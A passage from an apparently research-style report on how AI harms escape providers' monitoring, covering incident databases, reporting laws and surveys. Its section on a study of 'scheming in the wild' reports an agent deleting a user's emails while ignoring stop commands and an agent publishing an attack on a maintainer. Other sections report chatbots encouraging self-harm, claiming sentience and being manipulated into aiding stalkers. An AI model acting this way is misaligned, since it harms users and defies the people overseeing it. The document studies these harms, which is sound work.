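Usage figures would help researchers trace slow changes in society, but some AI use never appears in any provider's figures. In other cases, the provider has a record of the request but not of what the user did with the answer, which may have harmed someone who has never used a chatbot. A harmful activity can also be spread over several services, each handling only a part that looks harmless.

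### Victims who are not users

Suppose a man uploads a colleague's photo to a "nudify" app, which uses AI to make a fake nude of her. She has no account with the app, so she can't report the image through it. If he keeps the picture to himself, she may never find out. If he posts it, she can complain to her employer, the police or the social network, but none of them can easily tell which model produced it. Watermarks might help, though Rao and colleagues cite a warning, made about AI agents, that they are too unreliable to establish who is accountable.

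The earlier formula for reported harm needs another factor here, the chance that the victim can identify the product. Suppose an app makes fake nudes of 1,000 people. If 60% of them find out, 90% of those realise AI was involved, 5% of those identify the app, and 20% of those complain to its operator, the operator receives about five complaints. It is also unlikely to act on them, because making fake nudes is the service it sells.

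Most of the available evidence comes from where people share the pictures or advertise the apps. Companies use the Lantern programme to warn one another about child sexual exploitation. In 2025 its members shared 5,641 warnings about AI-related material, up from 327 in 2024, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*. The most common type was a link to a nudify service. Social media companies supplied all of these warnings. The number of companies sharing warnings of any kind also rose, from 8 to 15, so the increase doesn't mean that there was 17 times as much abuse.

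Victims of voice-clone fraud usually find out. For example, a woman gets a call from someone who sounds like her son and asks for money, and she learns the truth when she calls her son that evening. She may tell her bank or the police, but she probably has no recording of the call and can't know whose software produced the voice. The software company has a voice sample and a few sentences of text, which might look much the same if the customer were dubbing a film. Mengesha and colleagues would use surveys and census data to estimate even the number of people who receive such calls.

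Stalking can leave the victim with even less evidence. Mehrotra (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts* that such prompts could get chatbots to help stalkers spy on their victims. A woman whose former husband is tracking her may notice only that he always seems to know where she is. She might suspect her phone, but she has little reason to suspect that he asked a chatbot for help. If the police later find the conversation on his computer, the provider will learn about the harm only if the police report it to the company.

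To learn which innocent-looking requests led to harm, and how often, a provider needs to know what happened afterward. It can refuse plainly harmful requests without that information. But a woman checking her own phone for tracking software may ask almost the same questions as a man trying to install it on someone else's. If the provider refuses both, it protects the man's intended victim but leaves the woman without help, and it can't tell from its logs which outcome is more common.

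### Two influence campaigns

OpenAI's investigation of two covert influence campaigns shows that a provider can learn some things about a campaign from its logs but has to find out others elsewhere. The company announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) that it had disrupted both. The Russian campaign, which OpenAI calls Dark Clark, mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. The Iranian one used at least seven invented journalists to place articles about the war between the United States and Iran.

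The operators of the Russian accounts used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, in which they discussed wages, hiring and firing at the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank in Latin America. OpenAI concluded that they probably controlled it (Johnson, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, 2026). But in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators use its models to create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian, Iranian ChatGPT Influence Operations* (2026). The think tank's local staff, who apparently did not know they worked for Russians, wrote much of what it published. If the operators had written their reports without ChatGPT, OpenAI would have had far less evidence.

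| Question | Evidence in the logs | Evidence from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone publish the material? | The operators' own claims of success | More than 60 articles from the think tank, and almost 100 under the Iranian operation's bylines |
| Did the public notice? | Scripts for fake recordings, forged leaks and batches of comments | Fact-checks and official denials of Russian claims, but few reactions to the Iranian comments |
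| Who was behind the Russian campaign? | Repeated questions about Politology, a Russian influence network | Activities that others had already linked to Politology |

Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, notes that in some reports, the operators exaggerated their successes or took credit for things that had happened without them. In Peru, they posed as education officials and emailed schools instructions to hold events about Ukraine, which they planned to use as propaganda. They reported that some schools had complied and sent photographs. OpenAI confirmed that articles about the events had appeared in the media, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to one of them. This coverage is good evidence that the story spread, but weaker evidence that the schools held the events.

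OpenAI also could not determine whether Politology ran the campaign. Three months earlier, outside investigators had found invoices showing that Politology paid for ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, but they did not establish whether it paid for the Dark Clark accounts.

OpenAI rated the campaigns' impact on a scale from 1, for a campaign that stays within a single community, to 6, for one that leads to a policy response or another concrete action such as violence (Dark Reading, *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*). The Russian campaign scored 5 and the Iranian one 4, whereas most of those that OpenAI tracks score 1 or 2. OpenAI can't determine this score from chat logs alone, because it depends on what other people read and did. For example, the Russian group released a fake recording in which a water company employee said that the Bolivian government was about to cut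 off the water to La Paz. A script for the recording wouldn't show whether anyone would believe it, but the government's denial suggests that officials thought people might.

### Facebook in Myanmar

Social media companies have faced the same difficulty with much more serious violence. In August 2018, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported on atrocities against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. Euronews (2018) reported that the mission's investigators had compiled hundreds of accounts of crimes including gang rape, the killing of children and the burning of hundreds of villages. The mission called the role of social media "significant" and said that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hate in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. A family could lose their home to a mob that had read the posts even if no one in the family had a Facebook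 account.

Language was one reason Facebook struggled to moderate hate speech from Myanmar. In April 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that the company would hire dozens of Burmese speakers to deal with it, according to CyberScoop. A Reuters review that summer still found a lot of content attacking the Rohingya and other Muslims. Reviewers who can't read Burmese can't judge a Burmese post, however many people report it. An AI provider could have the same problem if its classifiers work poorly in a language that many of its users speak.

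Reports from outsiders did not reliably help either. The Intercept (2018) reported that Facebook had disregarded five UN reports of calls for the murder of a human rights worker. Facebook had been told about this harm, so it was not undetected, but the case suggests that an ordinary villager's complaint might have achieved little.

Nobody established how much of the violence the posts had caused. The mission regretted that Facebook could not provide data on the spread of hate speech in Myanmar specifically. It recommended an independent examination that would cover how far posts and messages had led to real-world violence (recommendations reprinted in Sri Lanka Brief). Facebook commissioned an assessment from the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), which appeared that November. BSR wrote that the relationship between Facebook posts and offline harm was "not fully understood",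 though posts had been linked to violence. A commentary on techyes (2018) complained that BSR had described the country's politics at length instead of investigating that relationship. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Facebook accepted that before 2018 it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite offline violence.

It was hard to tell how much Facebook contributed to the attacks on the Rohingya, because discrimination against them had been building for decades before Facebook became popular in Myanmar. Some attacks would surely have happened without it. But comparing Facebook's posts with the UN's testimony by place and date might have shown whether attacks tended to follow surges of hateful posts. An AI provider would find this comparison even harder, because it usually doesn't know where users post the text its model writes.

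### Models that run on other people's computers

A company that releases an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine its answers, so that anyone can download and run it. The company can't see the messages people send to those copies or ban anyone from using them. The same is true of a model that runs entirely on a phone, unless the phone sends records back.

Large companies now use open-weight models for routine work. In a November 2026 joint report with the House's China committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models but that much of this use is hard to track. The two committees' Republican chairmen based the report partly on documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

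Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that an assistant built on them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another version summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run.

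If Airbnb's assistant gave harmful advice in one exchange in 10,000, there would be eight such exchanges a day. Alibaba would have no record of them because the models run on servers in the United States, but Airbnb could still find them in its own logs. Open weights therefore don't always prevent monitoring, but they leave it to whoever runs the model. That may be a large company with a safety team or an individual who doesn't intend to monitor their own use.

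The total amount of use is unknown. Sales figures would not include Airbnb and DoorDash, which had paid the Chinese developers nothing, and anyone can adapt a model and pass it on under a new name. The committees call their three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", and three examples are too few to estimate market share. The chairmen also have some reason to emphasise how far the Chinese models have spread, because they want the country to build American alternatives. But the figures from Airbnb and DoorDash come from the companies themselves, and they are large enough to show that a provider's traffic is an incomplete record of how people use AI.

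Open models are becoming more capable of serious damage, so the most dangerous users have less need for the monitored services. The committees report that in September 2026 an American AI developer tested the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu and found that it could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release five months earlier because of its hacking ability. They add that a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model.

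The committees also cite public reports that an attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to attack several of South Korea's largest banks that autumn. If the attacker ran the model on their own machines, no AI company had traffic that could reveal the attack, and the banks had to detect it themselves.

A provider can also misread its own figures when unmonitored models are available to download. Suppose it bans 1,000 fraudsters and fraud on its service falls by half. Its logs would look the same whether the fraudsters gave up or switched to one of those models.

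### Customers who keep the logs

Some use goes through a provider's servers but leaves the provider with little to examine afterwards. A hospital or law firm may have a no-retention contract, under which the provider deletes each request soon after answering it. The provider can still run a classifier while the model is answering, but it can't later summarise months of activity from one account or search past conversations for a newly defined category of harm.

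More often, the provider and the deployer each hold part of the record. With the shared hiring tool described earlier, the provider may not know whom each employer hired, and an employer doesn't know how the tool treated applicants to other employers. A rejected applicant knows what happened to her afterwards, but she may not know that a model assessed her.

Rao and colleagues quote earlier research which found that developers don't know how customers use their models unless a deployer monitors that use or passes on what it learns. Deployers can't always pass this information on, because their logs may contain personal data that they can't legally share without consent. Providers have also made privacy commitments to business customers. Some of the workshop attendees complained that they couldn't tell what outside applications did with their data. If staff use a personal account for a work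 question, the employer has no record of it, and the provider may have no sign that it involved a business.

Regulators may not be able to assemble a complete record of incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems are to go to national authorities, while reports about the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks go to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a mandate to combine the two sets of reports. Only providers have to report incidents with the general-purpose models, although a deployer may be the first to learn that something went wrong.

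There are good reasons to keep these records apart. A hospital, for example, should not give an AI company its patients' conversations so that the company can look for problems it hasn't yet thought of. The hospital could more easily share totals, such as how many of the model's suggestions its doctors overruled.

### Warnings between companies

When an activity involves several services, companies can sometimes connect the parts by sharing what they find. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation on Anthropic's service that involved the same actor as one OpenAI had disrupted the year before. OpenAI made the connection because Anthropic had published a detailed report, but only after both companies had separately noticed something wrong.

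Lantern, which the Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched in 2023, makes this kind of exchange routine for cases of child sexual exploitation. A company that finds abuse on its service can share a signal, such as a web address, the digital fingerprint of a file or details of an account. Other members compare the signal with their records, investigate any match, and act only if they find a violation of their own rules. By the end of 2025, Lantern had 31 member companies, including three financial institutions.

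In one case, Meta investigated a suspected abuse network after a police request and shared its findings. The payments company Block then identified 18 connected accounts on its Cash App service, closed them and reported them to the authorities, and several arrests followed. According to the Tech Coalition, Block would have struggled to recognise the payments as evidence of abuse without Meta's information.

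The programme's totals are harder to interpret. The figures for 2024 come from the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* and the later report:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that took part regularly | 12 | 23 |
| Accounts that companies acted against | 102,082 | about 31,500 |
| Web addresses that companies blocked or removed | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content that companies acted against | 7,048 | 17,778 |

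The number of accounts fell by more than two-thirds while regular participation nearly doubled. Abuse may have declined or moved elsewhere, but the drop could easily have a more ordinary cause, since companies report their results voluntarily and have been changing how they count them. For the same reasons, the Tech Coalition describes the totals as a minimum. It also wants members to share newer signals, because old ones often concern abuse that other companies have already dealt with.

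Only 6,941 of the 983,602 signals that members shared in 2025, or 0.7%, were account information. Account details are probably more useful than web addresses for finding the same person on another service, though a web address can help another company block a page. The Tech Coalition says that account signals have declined and that it wants companies to share several pieces of information about each case.

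Sharing more information would increase the damage from mistakes. If one company wrongly labels a man as an abuser and thirty others trust that label, he could lose his email, his games and his bank account in the same week. Lantern therefore does not allow members to ban people automatically based on a signal. The Tech Coalition also had the consultancy BSR review the human rights risks of including financial institutions in Lantern and of sharing signals about AI-generated material.

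AI providers could benefit from a similar exchange, and Lantern planned to recruit more companies that offer AI products in 2026. Extending such an exchange to other harms would be harder. Companies broadly agree on what child sexual exploitation is, and the law requires many of them to report it, but they have no such agreement about political persuasion or emotional dependence. An exchange also won't reveal an activity that looks innocent to every company involved, because a company has to recognise a harm before it can warn others.

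## What AI incident databases leave out

AI incident databases are public collections of events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Most entries come from the news, so the databases don't depend on companies sharing what they know. They can include victims who have never used the product and harm that left no trace in a provider's logs. But they leave out the many harms that nobody makes public.

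### Volunteers and news feeds

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, who mostly submit news articles, along with some court filings, academic papers and social media posts. Human editors then decide whether a submission describes a new incident. If it describes one already in the database, they usually add it to the existing entry, according to the database's editorial guide. The database held 1,460 incidents in spring 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, and it is growing faster. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counted 148 new entries from May to July 2026, compared with 108 in Atherton's roundup for the three months to January.

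*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024. The most common source was the Guardian, followed by The Verge and the New York Times. The number of named contributors has since grown to 123, and there are an unknown number of anonymous ones. But most of the contributors who described their methods to Mengesha and colleagues come across cases by chance while reading the news.

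The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, uses software instead. Its monitor takes news from Event Registry. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, that service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to an incident) and irrelevant stories. In spring 2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. By September the OECD website listed more than 17,000 incidents and hazards combined.

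The monitor has over six times as many incidents as the volunteers' database, partly because it counts some of them repeatedly. The software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a lawsuit filed months after a death can become a second incident. The monitor also counts some general stories about trends as incidents. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged both collections with a third, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC). After removing OECD entries without any actual harm and combining duplicates, they had 9,001 incidents since 2016, including 6,129 from the OECD monitor.

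### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to appear in a database. One of their examples is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language. For one rejected applicant, the filters might work like this:

1. **Detection:** someone has to notice the harm. She knows that the bank refused her, but not that it would have accepted her at another address.
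2. **Attribution:** someone has to recognise it as an AI failure. She may blame her income.
3. **Recording:** a record has to exist and survive. The bank may replace the model and delete the old scores.
4. **Disclosure:** the record has to reach someone who will report it. The bank has no reason to publish it, and she can't afford a lawyer.
5. **Capture:** the database has to pick up the report. A volunteer who reads the Guardian won't see a story in her local paper.
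6. **Scope:** the report has to fit the database's definition. An editor may decide that an article about unfair lending in general doesn't describe an incident.

The first four filters show in more detail the steps between a harm and a complaint to the provider, and the losses multiply in the same way. If 70% of cases pass each of the six filters, about 12% (0.7^6) reach the database. If half pass each one, only 1.6% do. Nobody has measured the real rates, but even moderate losses at each filter would keep most cases out of the database.

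Moderate differences in how often cases pass each filter also compound into large differences in the database. If a dramatic harm and a quiet one each affected 10,000 people, and 90% of the dramatic cases but only 50% of the quiet ones passed each of six filters, the database would contain about 5,300 dramatic cases and 160 quiet ones. The dramatic harm would look more than 30 times as common. Improving one filter wouldn't correct this. If the database captured every published report of the quiet harm, the number of quiet cases would only double, to about 310.

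A case can also take years to pass all six filters. In spring 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) added several apparently AI-manipulated videos of Croatian public figures, including one from 2023 and others from 2024. A count of 2023 incidents made at the end of that year would have missed the 2023 video.

### Harms that are not events

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it must be sudden. Li and colleagues point out that harms that accumulate without a single triggering event are therefore unlikely to appear. Their examples include the loss of critical thinking, which researchers can measure only over months or years.

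A student who lets a chatbot write her essays for four years loses the ability to write gradually, so there is no single event to submit to an incident database. An editor could create an entry called "students are losing the ability to write", but it would have no date and no clear number of victims, and it would count the same as an entry about one car crash.

The OECD's definition is broader, since it includes a "circumstance or series of events". This may not help much in practice, because the OECD's monitor uses groups of news articles about particular events.

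For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving minors, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor, and labelled each with one main harm to the individual. Sexualisation, mostly through fake images, accounted for 316 incidents and sexual exploitation for 131. Addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79, and desensitisation for none. They warn that this ranking reflects what becomes public, and that dependence and subtle persuasion rarely produce an event to report.

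A zero in the results doesn't necessarily mean that no incident involved that harm. The anxiety category is also empty, but a separate category for emotional distress, whose definition includes anxiety, has 36 cases. Each incident is assigned only one individual harm, so if a child became dependent on a chatbot and then injured herself, the incident would count under only one of those harms.

A slow harm can enter an incident database when it ends in an event that gets reported. In one case that Jiao and colleagues work through, a 14-year-old talked to a Character.AI companion for several months and died by suicide. They coded the harm as loss of life and recorded the months of attachment only as the kind of failure that preceded it. If he had instead drifted away from his friends and done badly at school, there would probably have been no article and no database entry.

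### The self-harm estimate

Mengesha and colleagues compared both databases with their estimate of how many US conversations included a reply that encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, only six of which were about individual people. The OECD monitor had eight for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but only one and three cases remained after the researchers removed general stories and duplicates.

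In an attempt to count victims, a language model read the 12 entries and estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, up from two the year before. Almost all of these came from two general entries, including the one based on OpenAI's own statistics.

The estimate itself has four steps:

1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025.
2. Its share of chatbot web traffic fell from about 75% to 60%, and about 18% of its users were in the United States. This gives 34 million American users of all chatbots at the start and 243 million at the end.
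3. Applying OpenAI's 0.15% to each week gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
4. The share with a bad reply comes from OpenAI's tests of its successive models.

I roughly divided 2025 into three periods, assuming that the number of users grew steadily during the year.

| | Relevant conversations | Share with a bad reply | Conversations with a bad reply |
|---|---|---|---|
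| 2024 | 4 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January to July 2025 | 5.4 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August and September 2025 | 2.5 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October to December 2025 | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |

These totals are probably much too high, as explained earlier, but even 1% of the 2025 total would be 40,000 conversations. The databases contain only a handful of individual cases.

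The databases mostly contain cases in which somebody was hurt or died, while the estimate counts bad replies, most of which presumably led to neither injury nor death. The estimate therefore doesn't mean that the databases missed millions of injuries. A bad reply that does no visible damage is unlikely to make the news. Mengesha and colleagues accept that this type of harm is too private for incident reports and that prevalence data from providers would suit it better.

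Several of the assumptions are uncertain. OpenAI published no comparable tests for the models before GPT-4o, so the 60% for early 2024 is a guess. Some users have more than one such conversation a week, which would make the totals too low, but a conversation that lasts several weeks is counted more than once, which would make them too high. ChatGPT's figures may also be a poor guide to companion apps such as Character.AI, which had 45 million monthly users in 2025. These apps are popular with teenagers and designed to agree with them.

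### Harm per use

The share of relevant conversations with a bad reply fell from 60% to 33%. Bad conversations grew by a factor of 1.7 while exposure tripled, so harm per exposure fell to 1.7/3, a little over half its earlier level. (Mengesha and colleagues print the fraction upside down, as 3/1.7, but the value they give, 0.55, is right.)

A constant error in the 0.15% figure would cancel out of this ratio. The fall comes almost entirely from OpenAI's test results, so its size depends heavily on whether other companies improved as quickly. If ChatGPT had two-thirds of the conversations in 2025 and every other chatbot stayed at 60%, the overall share would have fallen only to about 42%.

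Comparing whole years also hides what happened within them. On these assumptions, there were roughly 640,000 bad conversations in July 2025 but only 130,000 in December, about the same as in January 2024. The yearly totals show harm rising, even though it had fallen sharply by December. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

They use the two trends to sort harms into four groups:

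| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

Self-harm conversations are classified as "mitigating", which sounds more reassuring than it should because total harm in this group can still grow. To allow for error, the researchers drew many random values around each estimate. They assumed, as rough guesses, that the harm figures could be wrong by a factor of two and the exposure figures by a factor of 1.5. This gave a weight of 59% to mitigating, 10% to escalating and 32% to unclassifiable.

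Self-driving cars are a much easier case because there is an official count of the harm and mileage is a sensible measure of exposure. US regulators recorded 537 crashes involving automated driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The cars' estimated mileage grew faster, from 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 per million miles.

Deliberate harm is harder to measure because attackers don't report their attempts. Complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues declined to classify that trend, which seems right because nobody knows how many people received a scam with a deepfake in it.

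### What the law makes companies report

The crash figures exist because companies must report any crash above a certain severity in which the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. This requirement applies whether or not anyone has determined that the software was to blame, so a crash can't be left out for lack of that finding.

The rules written for AI in general are narrower:

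| | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | The same three kinds | 72 hours |

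Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, which also takes effect in January 2027. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Mengesha and colleagues complain that this leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. The definition would cover a patient's death caused by a failed diagnostic system, but probably not a teenager's growing dependence on a companion app. Biased hiring could qualify as a breach of fundamental rights, but an employer who sees a two-point gap among 200 applicants has no reason to think an incident has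 occurred.

The state laws are aimed at disasters, so neither a single suicide nor a chatbot that gave a million people slightly bad advice would come close to their thresholds. That is a defensible choice for laws about catastrophic risk, but the laws will add little to knowledge of everyday harm.

Under all of these laws, a company can report only the incidents it has detected, however short the deadline. Reporting under Article 73 also depends on establishing a causal link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, which is hard to do for a heart attack, a suicide or a lost skill.

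The public may not learn much from the reports either. Allmendinger and colleagues note that EU reports go to the authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues say that the California and New York laws don't require public disclosure. Companies seldom volunteer the information. Allmendinger's team could match some of the 9,001 incidents in the merged collection to company filings, and AI companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of those.

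Those filings are a rare example of compulsory public disclosure. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues took 1,901 incidents and checked whether the company responsible had disclosed that type of risk before or after the incident. In half of the cases, the company had not disclosed it at either time. Companies had disclosed the risk types behind 67% of system failures, such as security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as damage to public information or elections.

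Changes to Google's search algorithms cut the traffic of independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80% in 2024, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, listed no matching risk in its filings. A harm spread over millions of people seldom leads to a lawsuit large enough to worry investors, so disclosure rules designed for investors tend not to capture it.

### What the databases are good for

Mengesha and colleagues defend the databases as a lower bound on the true number of cases, not a complete record. The bound holds if editors have removed duplicates and the allegations are true. Even a low bound is useful, because six well-documented cases are enough to refute a company's claim that something never happens.

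The entries also contain detail that statistics lack. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database and 4,743 related reports, with up to 58 reports per incident. They acknowledge that news articles rarely contain enough technical detail for engineers to learn what went wrong. Aviation databases, which inspired this one, draw on investigations by specialists, whereas only 5.8% of new AI incidents had any official response from a developer or deployer. But Richards and colleagues found that the articles show who complained, who apologised and when lawmakers acted. Incidents with no known developer, mostly deepfakes, seemed to provoke the strongest demands for new laws.

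The most useful feature of AI incident databases for finding harms that providers miss may be which victims they include. Li and colleagues found that most of the 499 incidents they studied harmed people who had not used the AI system themselves, such as the subjects of fake pornography. Those victims are almost absent from usage monitoring. Reporting bias probably exaggerates their share, since journalists are more likely to cover deepfakes than a user's private embarrassment, but the databases clearly include people whom a provider's complaints form doesn't reach.

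Incident databases can also sometimes give early warning. A few entries about an unfamiliar kind of harm may be enough to start an investigation, much as a few unusual birth defects were enough to prompt doctors to investigate. The databases are less useful for showing that a familiar harm has become more common. The OECD says that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news, so a rising count may partly reflect how much journalists are writing about AI.

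### Collecting incidents from public posts

One way to depend less on journalists is to collect cases directly from users. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, tried this for scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers didn't intend. Many such cases are too technical or too minor for the news. The team searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts with screenshots of AI conversations or links to them, and used language models to find the relevant ones:

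| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected, October 2025 to March 2026 | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a first, generous screening | 183,420 |
| Posts with clear evidence, scoring at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates | 698 |

In one incident, an AI agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails and ignored repeated commands to stop. In the highest-scoring incident, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse, though some users permanently lost data. The count also includes behaviour that was only misaligned or only covert, and 516 of the 698 incidents received the lowest qualifying score.

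The weakest point is authenticity, because screenshots are easy to fake, unlike shared links to conversations, and a user may leave out the instruction that caused the odd behaviour. The researchers instructed the model to give lower scores to jokes, promotions and ordinary errors. On 52 test posts, its scores agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other.

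But 52 posts are far too few to measure a small rate of false alarms. Only about one in 200 screened posts, 895 in total, were above the threshold. If the model accepted just one in 400 irrelevant posts, around 460 of those 895 would be mistakes.

The number of incidents per month rose from 65 to 319, or 4.9-fold, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. Growing chatter about scheming therefore doesn't explain the whole increase. But the comparison doesn't account for how much people used AI agents. If people gave agents five times as many tasks in March as in October, the risk per task might not have changed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that greater use of agents, or better reporting, could be responsible.

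Public posts can report incidents that the news doesn't cover, and they appear quickly, sometimes within minutes. But a user has to notice something wrong and care enough to post about it, and on X those users are disproportionately people who work with AI. The search found many cases of deleted files and disobeyed commands, but no clear case of unfaithful reasoning, in which a model's stated reasons differ from its real ones. The researchers suspect that this is because users can't easily tell when it happens.

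## Methods that find what monitoring misses

People who believe that a chatbot harmed them sometimes give researchers their whole chat history. Unlike a screenshot on X, which shows one moment of a conversation, the full history can show how the trouble developed over months.

### Donated chats

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm, or whose families reported it. Some had answered a public appeal, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support community for people emotionally harmed by AI. One of the 19 had died by suicide.

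The logs contain 391,562 messages, too many to label by hand. The team wrote definitions of 28 behaviours, such as a user declaring romantic interest or a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and used a Gemini model to detect each one. On a test set of 560 messages, the model agreed with most human raters 78% of the time. Two researchers checked every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. The model was right about 69 of the 81 messages it flagged as suicidal, but only 82 of the 133 it flagged as violent.

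Many of these users seem to have enjoyed the conversations that harmed them. The chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of its messages. After a message from the user or the chatbot expressing romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages. A provider that treated long conversations as a sign of success would have rated these among its most successful.

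When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 10%. It encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases. (One passage in the paper gives 17%, which is probably a slip, since that is the share in which the chatbot discouraged violence.)

Donated chats are good for discovering what an unfamiliar harm looks like, but they can't show how common it is. Chats are donated only if the user or a relative realised that something went wrong, so people who still believe in their supposed discoveries are missing. The researchers also excluded logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group. The chatbot implied that it was sentient in 18 of the 19 logs, but nobody knows how often it does so in equally long chats with users who come to no harm. Applying the same 28 definitions to such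 chats would be a good next step.

### Surveys that include non-users

A survey of a representative sample can estimate how common an experience is, because it includes people who came to no harm and people who never use AI. It can also reach victims who have no account with the provider, such as people who have received a voice-clone call.

As with bullying on Instagram, counting people can give a very different impression from counting what happens on the service. Moore and colleagues cite nationally representative surveys in which 16% of US adults had used AI for social companionship and 24% had used chatbots for mental health. Anthropic has estimated that only 2.9% of conversations with Claude are for emotional support, companionship and similar purposes. The surveys and the estimate cover different products, but both could be right even for a single product if many users had a few emotional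 conversations and many more about work.

Survey results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Moore and colleagues cite one survey of US teenagers in which 13% said they used generative AI for emotional support, and another in which 52% said they regularly used AI for companionship. Researchers who want to detect a trend have to ask the same questions every year, since a change in wording could easily look like a change in behaviour.

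Asking people whether AI has harmed them, as Instagram asked its users about bad experiences, finds only the harms they have noticed. A survey can avoid this limitation by first measuring loneliness or sleep with standard questions, and asking about AI use separately. For example, someone who is grateful to a chatbot can still report having seen no friends this month. Surveying the same people each year also lets researchers follow those who have stopped using the chatbot, which a provider can't do with its logs.

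Surveys are much worse at finding rare harms. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of its users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, a sample of 10,000 would include about seven such people, and they may be less likely to answer. Surveys also can't easily show whether chatbot use causes loneliness or results from it.

### Randomised trials

In a randomized trial, researchers assign people to groups at random, so the groups should differ only by chance at the start. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the OpenAI and MIT trial. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups. Each group had one of three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) and one of three kinds of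 conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or anything the person liked). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

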